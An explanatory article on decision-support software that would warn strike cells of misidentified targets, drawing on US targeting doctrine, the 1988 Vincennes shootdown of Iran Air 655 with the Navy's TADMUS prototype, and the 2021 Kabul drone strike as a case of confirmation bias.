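# Decision aids that warn of mistaken targets before a strike

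## How strikes are approved and what a checking aid would do

Armed forces sometimes kill civilians because the people who ordered a strike mistook them, or the building they were in, for a military target. A checking aid is software meant to catch that error before the strike. It looks for signs that a proposed strike may be mistaken, such as old intelligence or contradictory reports, and warns the people deciding. It does not propose targets. The main published design is a 2022 proposal from the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation.

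A warning's usefulness depends on when it arrives and who receives it. It would go to a strike cell, the group of officers, analysts and lawyers who assess a proposed target and approve or direct the attack. The United States publishes its procedure in some detail, and NATO's closely resembles it.

### A planned strike

Suppose an analyst believes that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds rockets. Under the procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the analyst's command nominates the warehouse as a target and opens an electronic folder for the evidence. Analysts work out what the building does for the enemy and where a weapon should land. A board then validates the target by confirming that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when forces may fire. Hospitals, schools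 and other protected places are listed in a separate database, the no-strike list, and a commander who wants to attack one must first get it removed from the list.

Vetting, an optional step before validation, is the closest thing in the process to a checking aid. A commander can ask the intelligence agencies to look again at a target that analysts may well have mischaracterised, or that civilians may also be using. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and draw effort away from the riskiest cases. Software might make it possible to check every target, but commanders would be as free to disregard its answers as they now are to disregard the agencies'.

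Next, specialists choose a weapon and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian objects around the target. The estimate goes through levels of increasing detail. Van Hoofstat (2018), in *Targeting*, shows the first four levels as distances from the target, shrinking from 500 metres to 20, and the fifth as a count of expected casualties. In one example, a headquarters in Tripoli, the estimate is 250 casualties by day and 12 by night, and the resulting instruction is to attack only at night. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

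Military lawyers advise throughout. A central question for them is proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They answer it using the facts in the folder. If the folder wrongly describes a grain store as a rocket store, a careful lawyer can approve the attack without making any legal error.

Once the commander approves the list of targets, the warehouse goes into the air tasking order, the document that assigns aircraft to missions for a given day. During the mission, before releasing the weapon, the crew and their controllers still have to confirm that they are looking at the right building and that nothing important has changed.

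According to the US Air Force's 2021 *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally work 72 to 96 hours ahead of a 24-hour period of operations. That leaves plenty of time for a computer to compare dates and addresses, and for a person to follow up on whatever it finds.

Even when there is time to recheck a target, nobody may do so. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a study by a law professor and an investigative reporter, draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria. One assessment covers the March 2017 strikes on four sites in Tabqa, Syria. Planners had picked the sites long before, but waited to strike until allied ground troops were ready to enter the town. The evidence that one site was a headquarters came from a single report almost six months old. The files on a supposed weapons factory were ten and twenty-eight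 months old, and they recorded that the building had been a bakery and food distribution centre. The military accepted that ten civilians had died in the strikes, but rejected claims of deaths at the supposed factory for lack of evidence. In their doctrine, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff want intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns if considerable time has passed since a target was validated, but somebody has to notice the delay. A checking aid could do that by reading the dates on the file, which is one of the easiest jobs to give it.

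### A target that appears suddenly

Now suppose a blue van drives away from the warehouse, and an analyst watching by drone thinks it is carrying rockets to a launch site. The van isn't on any list, so the strike cell has to do in one sitting the work that took days for the building. The military calls this dynamic targeting.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide an unplanned strike into steps. Sensors find a possible target, such as a van, and fix its position while analysts observe and analyse its characteristics to establish what it is, which is called positive identification. Somebody keeps the van in view while the targeting cell validates it as a target, checks the legal and other restrictions, estimates collateral damage, chooses a weapon and approves the strike. Then an aircraft fires. The same general standard of diligence applies as for a planned target, but the cell may know much less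 about the van when it decides. If the sensors lose the van, the cell will probably have to identify it again. Where one aircraft carries both the camera and the missile, coordination and approval may be much shorter.

The time available can be very short. The US Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle* explains that crews can strike a sudden target within minutes of receiving the information, and that it is a misconception that aircraft need 72 to 96 hours' notice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* describes a B-52 attack on Taliban troops and tanks in Afghanistan that took 19 minutes. That case was easy because the tanks stood on a ridge, in plain view of an air controller close enough to identify them. A van in town traffic would be harder to identify because it looks like many other vans.

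For a target like this, a check that takes an analyst an afternoon is useless. A useful check has to run automatically while the van is moving and raise a question that the cell can settle in the minutes it has. The gap between the two kinds of strike may also narrow. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that decision-support software offers a chance to revisit the "decades-old" 72-hour timeline for planning daily air missions. The hours saved could go to checking, or planning could simply get shorter.

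### The wrong target, and harm beside the right one

Misidentification means attacking civilians or a civilian object after mistaking them for a military target. Collateral damage is harm to civilians near a correctly identified target. People conflate the two in everyday speech and in many official statements of regret, but the remedies have little in common.

Hathaway and Khan give a clear example of misidentification. In November 2016, a US special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, in Syria. Its operators saw white bags inside a walled compound and judged them to be ammonium nitrate, an ingredient of homemade bombs. They hit a truck that had left the compound, saw what looked like further explosions, and took these as proof of what it carried. On that basis they got approval to strike three buildings. A later review found no ammonium nitrate, and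 the compound was probably a cotton gin. The review also found no further explosions; a nearby wall had reflected the effects of the first blast.

The bombing of Hawija, Iraq, in June 2015 went wrong in a different way. Coalition aircraft attacked a car bomb factory, and nobody in Hathaway and Khan's account disputes that it was one. The planners expected no civilian deaths and listed a shed as the nearest civilian concern. They did not know that displaced families were living around the industrial district. The stored explosives went off, and as many as 70 civilians died. The US Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that the staff had spent hours reworking the plan to lower the damage estimate enough to permit the strike.

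Better forecasting of secondary explosions might have saved people in Hawija, but it would not have helped the workers at the gin. A damage estimate takes the target's identity as given and covers only other people nearby. If the file lists a driver as a fighter, the forecast excludes the driver's death from civilian harm. Similarly, an accurate bomb with a small warhead may spare the neighbours, but it will still hit the wrong house if that house was targeted by mistake.

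In an intermediate case, the target is genuine but the cell fails to see the civilians inside it. Hathaway and Khan count these incidents separately from misidentification. A checking aid could look for both problems, but it would need different evidence for each, such as a reason to doubt what the cell believed about the bags at the gin, or signs of family life in the video of an occupied headquarters.

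Misidentification happens in two ways. In misperception, civilians seem hostile because of how they look or behave, or because of other information about them, as at the gin. In misassociation, somebody attaches true information about a real target to the wrong person, vehicle or place, as in the example of the blue van.

### Nominating and checking

Suppose the van from the warehouse did carry rockets. At a busy junction, the drone's camera lost it for forty seconds and then picked up another blue van, which belongs to a baker. Everything in the file is true of the first van, but the cell is now following the baker's.

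Software that nominates targets screens many candidates at once. It might compare phone locations, camera footage and past journeys for thousands of vehicles with the habits of known militants, and produce a ranked list. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes systems that mark a person as a possible target because that person's pattern of life (the observed routine of movements and activity) correlates with that of other suspects. If such a system wrongly picks out the baker's van, a vehicle that nobody was thinking of attacking enters the approval process. If it overlooks the rocket van, the enemy can keep using it.

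A checking aid works on one strike that somebody has already proposed. It takes in the file, the dates of the reports, the no-strike list and the video of the chase, and outputs either a flag, which is a warning about that strike, or nothing. A useful flag here would give the time of the forty-second gap and state that the van has a roof rack it did not have before the junction. An analyst could replay the video and settle the matter in a minute or two.

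The two errors also have different consequences. If the aid wrongly casts doubt on the rocket van, the cell loses time and perhaps the target, and the rockets may go on to kill people. If it gives no warning about the baker's van, the strike goes ahead as it would have without the software. The main attraction of checking targets rather than nominating them is that, in principle, a bad checking aid puts no new civilians in danger of being struck.

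The principle holds only if people keep working as they did before. An analyst who used to replay every broken track may stop once software can do it, and then an aid that misses the gap is worse than no aid. Blanchard and Bruun warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own critical judgement. They also point out that a wrong output from decision-support software does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Likewise, a correct flag from a checking aid saves the baker only if somebody believes it and gives up a strike that the whole cell has been working towards.

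Calling software a checking aid does not guarantee that a force will use it only for checking. Blanchard and Bruun note that one system can filter information, make forecasts and recommend actions, and that its role depends partly on how a force sets it up. A force could easily turn a program that scores proposed strikes for doubt into one that recommends the strikes with the lowest scores. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that, in the Israeli military's reported use, tools of a kind often presented as mere assistance have become increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Dorsey (2025) accepts in *Proportionality under Pressure* that such software can sometimes help to protect civilians, but objects to the assumption that human oversight will correct its errors.

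Four outcomes are possible when a checking aid looks for misidentification:

| | Target misidentified | Target correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid raises a flag** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Aid raises no flag** | Miss | Correct silence |

Blanchard and Bruun use "false positive" to mean that a system mistakes a civilian for a threat, which is close to the opposite of a false alarm from a checking aid. Flags about bystanders need a separate score, based on whether bystanders were present.

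A more sensitive aid usually catches more mistaken targets but also raises more false alarms. Both are hard to measure because somebody has to find out afterwards what the target really was, and if the cell calls off the strike, it may never learn. Even when a strike is completed, the answer can be disputed. Hathaway and Khan report that misidentification played a part in 4 percent of the incidents the US military accepted as credible, against 17 percent at the sites that *New York Times* reporters visited.

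### The legal duties a flag would bear on

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilian nor specially protected. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. If they doubt whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is serving the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

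A flag could matter under each of these rules. It can give grounds for doubt, though the treaty does not fix how much doubt is enough, and it can point to a feasible check that the cell has not yet made, such as replaying forty seconds of video. It would rarely prove that a target was civilian, so it would not by itself oblige anyone to cancel the strike. In one case that Hathaway and Khan describe, the US military had taken a hospital in Mosul off a restricted list after concluding that civilians no longer used it. A week before the strike, it saw children at the building, which was evidence against that conclusion. The planners decided that attacking at night would ease the concern, and the strike killed at least four civilians.

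The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. They still have duties under customary law, and US policy sets many of the same requirements as the Protocol. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, and acknowledge that intelligence may turn out to be faulty after an attack has begun. In 2023 the US Defense Department revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

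A flag would also leave a record. Hathaway and Khan find substantial, though not universal, agreement among scholars that a reckless attack which kills civilians disproportionately can be a war crime. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustifiable risk, and a decision to override a flag and go ahead would be evidence that somebody knew of the risk. That might make officers take warnings seriously, but it might also make armed forces reluctant to install software that produces them.

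## The Vincennes shootdown of 1988 and the aid built in response

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The plane was an Airbus on a scheduled trip from Bandar Abbas, in Iran, to Dubai, but the ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing steadily throughout its flight, so investigators could compare the crew's beliefs with the data on their consoles.

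### Seven minutes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry and reconstructed the encounter minute by minute in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American warship, the USS Stark, the year before. Intelligence reports warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the cruiser opened fire on the boats. Captain Will Rogers was directing that fight from the combat information centre, where the crew track nearby ships and aircraft.

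At 06:47 the radar picked up flight 655 over the runway, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. Its transponder, a device that answers radio queries, was replying with code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use. An operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing instructions required for aircraft coming out of Iran. A sailor checked the airline timetable but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the darkness, the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the flight's late departure.

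The ship's crew began sending radio warnings at 06:49. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because they were busy with the climb and talking to two control centres. At 06:50 the identification supervisor saw a different reply on his indicator, code 1100 in Mode II, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the aircraft's symbol on the large screens.

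At 06:51, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the captain's air-warfare adviser told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander, who had no data link to check the identification, agreed but wanted a warning first. In the same minute, an officer who had watched the aircraft climb slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

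The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 06:52. Rogers held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. The altitude reports he received were correct until about 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed aircraft data over the internal voice circuit, began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The adviser relayed this to Rogers without checking the altitude on his own console. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet and eight miles from the ship.

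A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered telling their tactical officer, who did not remember hearing this. The captain of the Sides had also judged that the aircraft was not a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to the frigate.

### The recording and the crew's account

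| Moment | Ship's recording | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 06:50 | Mode III code 6760 only | Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675 |
| 15 miles away | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 miles away | 12,370 feet | A drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| Around the firing order | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| First missile launch | 12,950 feet | 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

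The right-hand column comes mostly from testimony, and different people supplied different entries.

Fogarty found a plausible technical cause for the wrong code. When the supervisor selected the airliner's symbol, his indicator began accepting replies from that part of the sky. The symbol then moved towards the ship, but the area from which the indicator accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A reply from a military aircraft parked there could have reached the ship, because atmospheric conditions that day were carrying signals unusually far. If so, this was misassociation, as with the blue van, because a true reply from a military aircraft was attached to an airliner.

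Nothing comparable explains the mistaken altitude reports. Flight 655 never descended before the missiles struck, and the coordinator's console would have shown it climbing. More than nine hours after the attack, the ship was still reporting that the plane had been at 7,800 feet and descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* noted that the Pentagon at first told the public the plane had been diving.

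### Scenario fulfillment and its rivals

Because the testimony and the tapes disagreed, Fogarty asked for help from a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that the coordinator, once convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment". It resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief, but goes further because the coordinator reported an altitude that his screen did not show. He also testified that he had queried the transponder again after the F-14 report and received only a Mode III reply, which did not change his mind.

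One man's error would have mattered less if somebody had checked it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry that the adviser needed only to glance at his console to check it. The adviser explained that he knew and trusted the people reporting: "I had no reason to doubt them." Rogers trusted the adviser in the same way. He had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's role, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a second check.

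The psychological account is an inference about one man's thoughts during half a minute, and Fogarty offered more ordinary explanations. The coordinator may have called out only the aircraft's distance, which was falling, and others may have mistaken it for altitude. Or he may have misread his screen and swapped the two numbers. Either mistake could happen without an expectation of attack, though such an expectation would help explain why so few people questioned the mistaken altitude.

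Some of the crew may also have misremembered when they saw certain readings. At least one recollection of 7,800 feet matches the aircraft's height about half a minute after the missiles hit, when it really was falling. Another possibility is that someone read a different aircraft's data because a track number was reused. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the Sides had given it. Three minutes later a British warship was using 4474 for a friendly attack aircraft more than 100 miles away. One of the Vincennes's operators briefly called up 4474 while that aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that some of the crew remembered for the airliner. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that doesn't settle whether someone read the wrong aircraft's data under 4474.

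Senior officers also disagreed about whether the errors mattered. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that they were not decisive. He reasoned that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile", and that an attacker could still have struck from 13,000 feet. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system.

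If Crowe was right, the main fault was the assumption that any aircraft from Iran was an enemy until proved otherwise, and better data about this aircraft might not have saved it. Crist ordered a correction to that instruction.

Iran denied that the shootdown was a mistake and accused the United States of a deliberate attack, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Fogarty dismissed the charge. Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655* says other critics blamed an overly aggressive captain. In their view, the trouble began before anyone misread the aircraft's altitude, and a better display would have addressed only the last part of it.

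### A display for and against

Fogarty recommended research on combat stress and two changes to the equipment. He wanted the Navy to consider adding real-time altitude to the large screens, which could not show it. He also wanted the transponder indicator to follow whichever aircraft the operator had selected. As a broader response, the Office of Naval Research sponsored Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme to find out how stress affects tactical decisions and what might reduce the harm.

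Before building the aid, researchers watched experienced crews work in a simulator. Hutchins and Kowalski describe these experiments in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (1993). *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996), the main account of the aid, lists the errors the crews made. Officers mixed up track numbers, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, and attached past events to the wrong aircraft. Some kept their first judgement of a contact through the whole exercise, regardless of later information. Because these errors occurred in a simulator, the mistakes aboard the Vincennes may not have been peculiar to that ship or to combat.

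However, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison report in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (1996) that most documented errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures in time. The aid therefore had to help crews recognise real attackers sooner as well as avoid shooting down airliners.

The prototype was a screen of six panels for the captain and the tactical action officer, the two people who decide whether to fire. One panel plotted each aircraft's height against its distance, so the officers could see whether it was climbing without having to remember earlier readings. Another showed the planned responses, such as warnings and jamming, with the earliest and latest time for each. Others summarised the selected aircraft's data, compared it with typical threats and ranked all contacts by priority. The prototype therefore directed the officers' attention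 towards possible targets as well as helping them check. Its designers wanted it to show the situation and the reasons for any suggestion, but to leave the decision to the officers, who had said they wanted the raw data before deciding to fire.

The "basis for assessment" panel was the closest to a checking aid. For each possible reading of an aircraft, threat or non-threat, it listed the evidence for and against, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept that reading.

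Such an aid on the Vincennes might have listed the aircraft's course towards the ship and the unanswered warnings as evidence for "threat". The evidence against it would have been the steady climb, the position inside a civilian air corridor and the absence of fighter radar. To accept "threat", Rogers would have had to assume that an F-14 was flying with its radar off. The Mode II code would probably not have appeared, because the ship's main computer system had never received one from the airliner.

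Hutchins and colleagues had two reasons for thinking that the panel would counter confirmation bias. First, people assessing a situation tend to form a few explanations from the first data they receive and then struggle to add others, even when later data contradict the ones they have. Because the panel always shows the rival explanation, they don't have to think of it themselves. Second, the panel shows which evidence is missing and which assumptions an explanation depends on, which can prompt someone to test them. If calling an aircraft a threat means assuming that it carries a weapon, for example, the captain might send a friendly aircraft to look.

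Some earlier evidence supported the idea. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts, by Martin Tolcott and F. F. Marvin, in which displays that made uncertainty explicit reduced the bias. They also cite work from 1993 that found confirmation bias among naval personnel trained in air defence.

### What the tests measured

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight teams of experienced officers in a simulated combat centre in San Diego. Each team worked through four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous contacts, using the prototype alongside the usual displays in two and the usual displays alone in the other two. They varied the order of the scenarios and conditions so that practice would not favour either condition.

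Researchers asked each team at set moments which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Teams using the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the important contacts had become obvious. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats.

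These gains are useful, but they mostly concern the danger of missing an attacker. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many neutral aircraft the teams engaged by mistake, with or without the prototype, which is the figure most relevant to flight 655. The nearest measures were warnings and illuminations, in which a ship points its fire-control radar at an aircraft. The researchers had predicted that better-informed teams would delay these provocative steps, but they found no difference in how many contacts the teams warned or illuminated. They suggested that holding back could reflect a commander's confidence in the tactical picture, but they would also have found no difference if the prototype had no effect on restraint.

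Officers rated the basis-for-assessment panel highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but their opinion is weaker evidence than actual prevented mistakes would be. They spent more time on the panels in the upper half of the screen, which supported quick decisions, than on those in the lower half, which showed the evidence for and against. The experiment could not isolate the effect of any one panel, so it did not test the theory about confirmation bias.

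The paper's abstract reports that teams with the prototype sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, but the detailed results show no difference in the overall rate of these messages. The teams did exchange less basic sensor data, and a smaller share of their clarifying messages concerned speed, height and electronic signals. This still matters because a spoken report of height went wrong on the Vincennes.

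The officers rated the prototype's usefulness at an average of 5.97 out of 7, and the researchers used their suggestions to build a second version. It joined the panels to the map, ran on two touch screens and added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The researchers dropped the comparison with typical threats, which officers had not liked or used as intended. The programme's last two years went into team experiments that combined the aid with training. In September 1998 the system was still a research prototype. *A Benchmark Usability Study of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Decision Support System* (Schmorrow, 1998) examined how easy it was to use.

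### Correct data that nobody used

The prototype would have fixed one defect on the Vincennes. Rogers's large screens could not show him whether the aircraft was climbing, so he depended on someone telling him. His adviser did not have that excuse, because his own console showed the correct height. In the simulator tests, observers found officers attending to the prototype in 66 percent of their one-minute checks, which is a lot for a new tool. But Rogers spent most of the last three minutes on the gunboats and a jammed gun, so he might not have looked at even a well-designed panel.

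A flag has the advantage of interrupting the crew. The ship's computers already held an "F-14" label that a crew member had entered and a transponder record with no military code. A simple program could have compared the two and warned that the label lacked support. A timetable check that allowed for time zones and late departures might also have found the flight. The height error would have been harder to flag because the false report was spoken and never entered into the computer. An automatic notice that the aircraft was climbing would have contradicted the report without having to detect it.

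Even a correct flag would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, because any aircraft can send a Mode III code, as Fogarty noted, and a fighter might use one as a disguise. The flag would have given the crew a reason for doubt, but they had little time to investigate and were instructed to treat a doubtful aircraft from Iran as an enemy.

About three minutes before Rogers fired, an officer correctly called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. But in Fogarty's account, the officer gave no reason and proposed no check, and the timeline shows nobody going back to the F-14 label afterwards. It would have been more useful to tell Rogers that the aircraft was climbing and that the computer had no military code for it, both of which the adviser could have confirmed from his seat.

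## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and confirmation bias

On 29 August 2021, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours, whereas the Vincennes's crew had only seven minutes to identify their target. The cell concluded that the car was carrying a bomb meant for the airport and destroyed it with a missile from a drone. The car held no bomb, and its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an electrical engineer working for a California-based aid group. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

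The US military investigated the strike twice. US Central Command, which oversaw operations in Afghanistan, finished the first inquiry within two weeks but released 66 partly redacted pages of it only after a lawsuit. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023), a New York Times article, describes those pages. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023), a legal scholar's study of strikes guided by aerial video, quotes them at length. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, led the second inquiry. His full report remains secret, but he briefed reporters, and the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his findings on one page.

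### A day of errands

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport, where US forces were running an evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of Central Command, described the lead-up to the strike in a briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the cell and the commanders at the airport received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them contradictory. One recurring detail was that the next attack would involve a white Corolla. Intelligence also pointed to a compound that Islamic State planners were using. As many as six drones watched it on the morning of the 29th, and a white Corolla arrived there at 8:52.

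The times below are McKenzie's. The hostile interpretations come mainly from the Central Command file, and most of the innocent ones come from New York Times reporters, whose account the NZ Herald carried.

| What the drones showed | How analysts read it | The innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52: a white Corolla stops at the watched compound | The car in the warnings | Ahmadi was calling at his boss's home on the way to work |
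| A man there hands over a bag | A match with intelligence on how the 26 August attack was carried out | The boss's laptop |
| From 9:05: men get in and out, some with bags | Accomplices | Colleagues travelling to and from work |
| 11:19: men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A match with a report, received at about that time, of a cell leader dropping off supplies | The aid group's office |
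| A winding route with many stops | An attempt to avoid security cameras | Work errands |
| A motorcycle nearby | The second vehicle in the warnings | Probably ordinary traffic |
| 2:00 to 3:47: men carefully load the boot | Explosives, judging by the size and the careful handling | Probably water canisters for Ahmadi's home |
| 4:51: the car backs into a walled courtyard and someone shuts the gate | A staging point for the attack | The family home |

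The warnings were partly true. The next day militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the first compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. So the error probably began as a misassociation, in which a true warning about one white Toyota was applied to another. The misperceptions came afterwards, as analysts mistook an aid worker's activities that day for an attacker's. It is still unclear exactly where Ahmadi stopped at 8:52. McKenzie insisted that the compound belonged to Islamic State, but another senior official told the Times that the safe house might have been next door to the boss's home.

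A white Corolla was a weak identifier. Luke Hartig, a former White House counterterrorism official, writes in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* that Corollas are the most common vehicles in Afghanistan and often turn up in threat reports. Krebs found nothing in the released pages to suggest that anyone tried to check the licence plate or identify the driver. McKenzie said that the military had tracked many other people that day, but none as closely, because it had limited resources and thought this was a good lead. As a result, the cell had much more video of Ahmadi than of anyone else who might have fitted the warning.

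McKenzie called the attack "not a rushed strike" but also said there had been no time to establish a pattern of life. Both statements can be true. Eight hours is too short to learn a man's weekly routine but long enough to find out who occupies a building. By McKenzie's timeline, the car spent about three and a half hours that day at the aid group's office.

### The last few minutes

The courtyard was about three kilometres from the airport, closer than the car had come all day. The rules required "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that the strike would not hurt civilians. The cell's commander judged that both conditions were met. The commander also thought this was the best moment to fire, because the car had stopped and the walls would contain some of the blast. Major General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the ground forces at the airport, asked several questions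 and agreed.

According to one witness in the Central Command file, a new report had arrived by then suggesting that the attackers would wait until the next day. That removed much of the reason for haste. The cell fired anyway because it was afraid of losing track of the car.

The missile hit at 4:53. The cell had reported two adult men, one inside the car and one outside. Said later confirmed that children had been visible in the courtyard two minutes before launch, though he thought this was "100 percent not obvious" to someone watching live. Nine seconds before launch, four adults and two children were in view. Analysts told investigators that trees and an overhang had blocked part of their view. One analyst noticed more movement from the house, but too late to react.

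A CIA drone was following the same car, and Khan confirmed that the drone had filmed children, possibly inside the car, moments before impact. Hartig, drawing on press reports, writes that the CIA's analysts were in a different place from the strike cell and that their information did not reach the operators in time. A checking aid connected only to the military's video would have missed that information too.

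The cell went on misreading events after the missile hit. It took a large fireball as proof that the car had held explosives, much as the task force in Syria had done at the probable cotton gin. Central Command later decided that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. Within three hours of the strike, analysts had gone through the video frame by frame and concluded that three children were dead. Yet Central Command announced that day that it had "no indications" of civilian casualties.

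### How weak clues add up to a strong belief

Said blamed "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Even a careful analyst can fall into confirmation bias by counting the same clue several times. An example with invented numbers shows how large the resulting error can be.

Suppose that 1 in every 100 cars like this one is a threat, so the odds are 1 to 99. Analysts then notice five ambiguous clues, such as a bag or a roundabout route, each three times as likely to appear if the car is a threat as if it isn't. Each clue multiplies the first number in the odds by three. The chance that the car is a threat is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

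| Clues counted | Odds that the car is a threat | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| Two | 9 to 99 | 8% |
| Three | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| Four | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| Five | 243 to 99 | 71% |

No single clue is strong, but together they make the threat more likely than not. This reasoning is sound as long as the clues are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the others, both among threatening cars and among harmless ones.

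Now suppose that the analysts misread the first stop as a visit to a bomb-maker, and that the other four clues look suspicious only because of that mistake. A heavy container looks like explosives if it comes from a bomb-maker's house, but like water if it comes from an office. The later clues therefore add nothing to the first. All five together justify multiplying the odds by three only once, which gives odds of 3 to 99, or a chance of about 3%. If someone then discovers that the first stop was innocent, the chance returns to 1%.

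The video is identical in both versions. At 3%, it makes sense to keep following the car, guard the airport gates and find out who owns the building. At 71%, with memories of the last bombing still fresh, a commander might well fire. The example also shows why longer surveillance may not help. Analysts see more bags and more stops with each extra hour, and if they interpret them all in light of the first mistake, they grow more confident without learning anything.

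Nobody has published the probabilities the Kabul cell had in mind, if any. The cell had real intelligence about the first compound, so its starting estimate should have been well above 1%. Some later clues also had their own support, such as the report about a cell leader dropping off supplies, though that match seems to have been a coincidence.

Krebs thinks that other biases also contributed, because the recent bombing made another one easy to imagine and the first judgement anchored later ones. Krebs also argues that live video draws attention away from less vivid information, such as the late report of a postponed attack. One case cannot show how much each of these mattered. The released testimony does show that the analysts were under pressure, with one saying that the risk of failing to stop an attack "weighed heavily".

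### What a checking aid would have to do

To catch this kind of error, an aid would first have to record the evidence behind each judgement. The entry "explosives in the boot" would link to the size of the containers, the careful handling and the earlier stop at the compound. The program could then remove the stop from the file and show the cell how strong the case was without it. Software can already store such links and calculate with clues that depend on one another, but entering the links is harder. An analyst may not realise that the containers look like explosives because of where the car has been, and the program can't detect that influence from the video. It would do better with simpler cases, such as two reports that cite the same informant.

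The aid would also have to keep a rival explanation in view, as the Navy's prototype display did in the 1990s. A current language model could write that explanation itself, using a log of the day's stops to suggest that the driver might be taking colleagues to work. Deciding how much weight to give the suggestion is harder, because it depends on how often harmless drivers in Kabul make many stops or carry water. Software can't supply those figures unless somebody has collected them.

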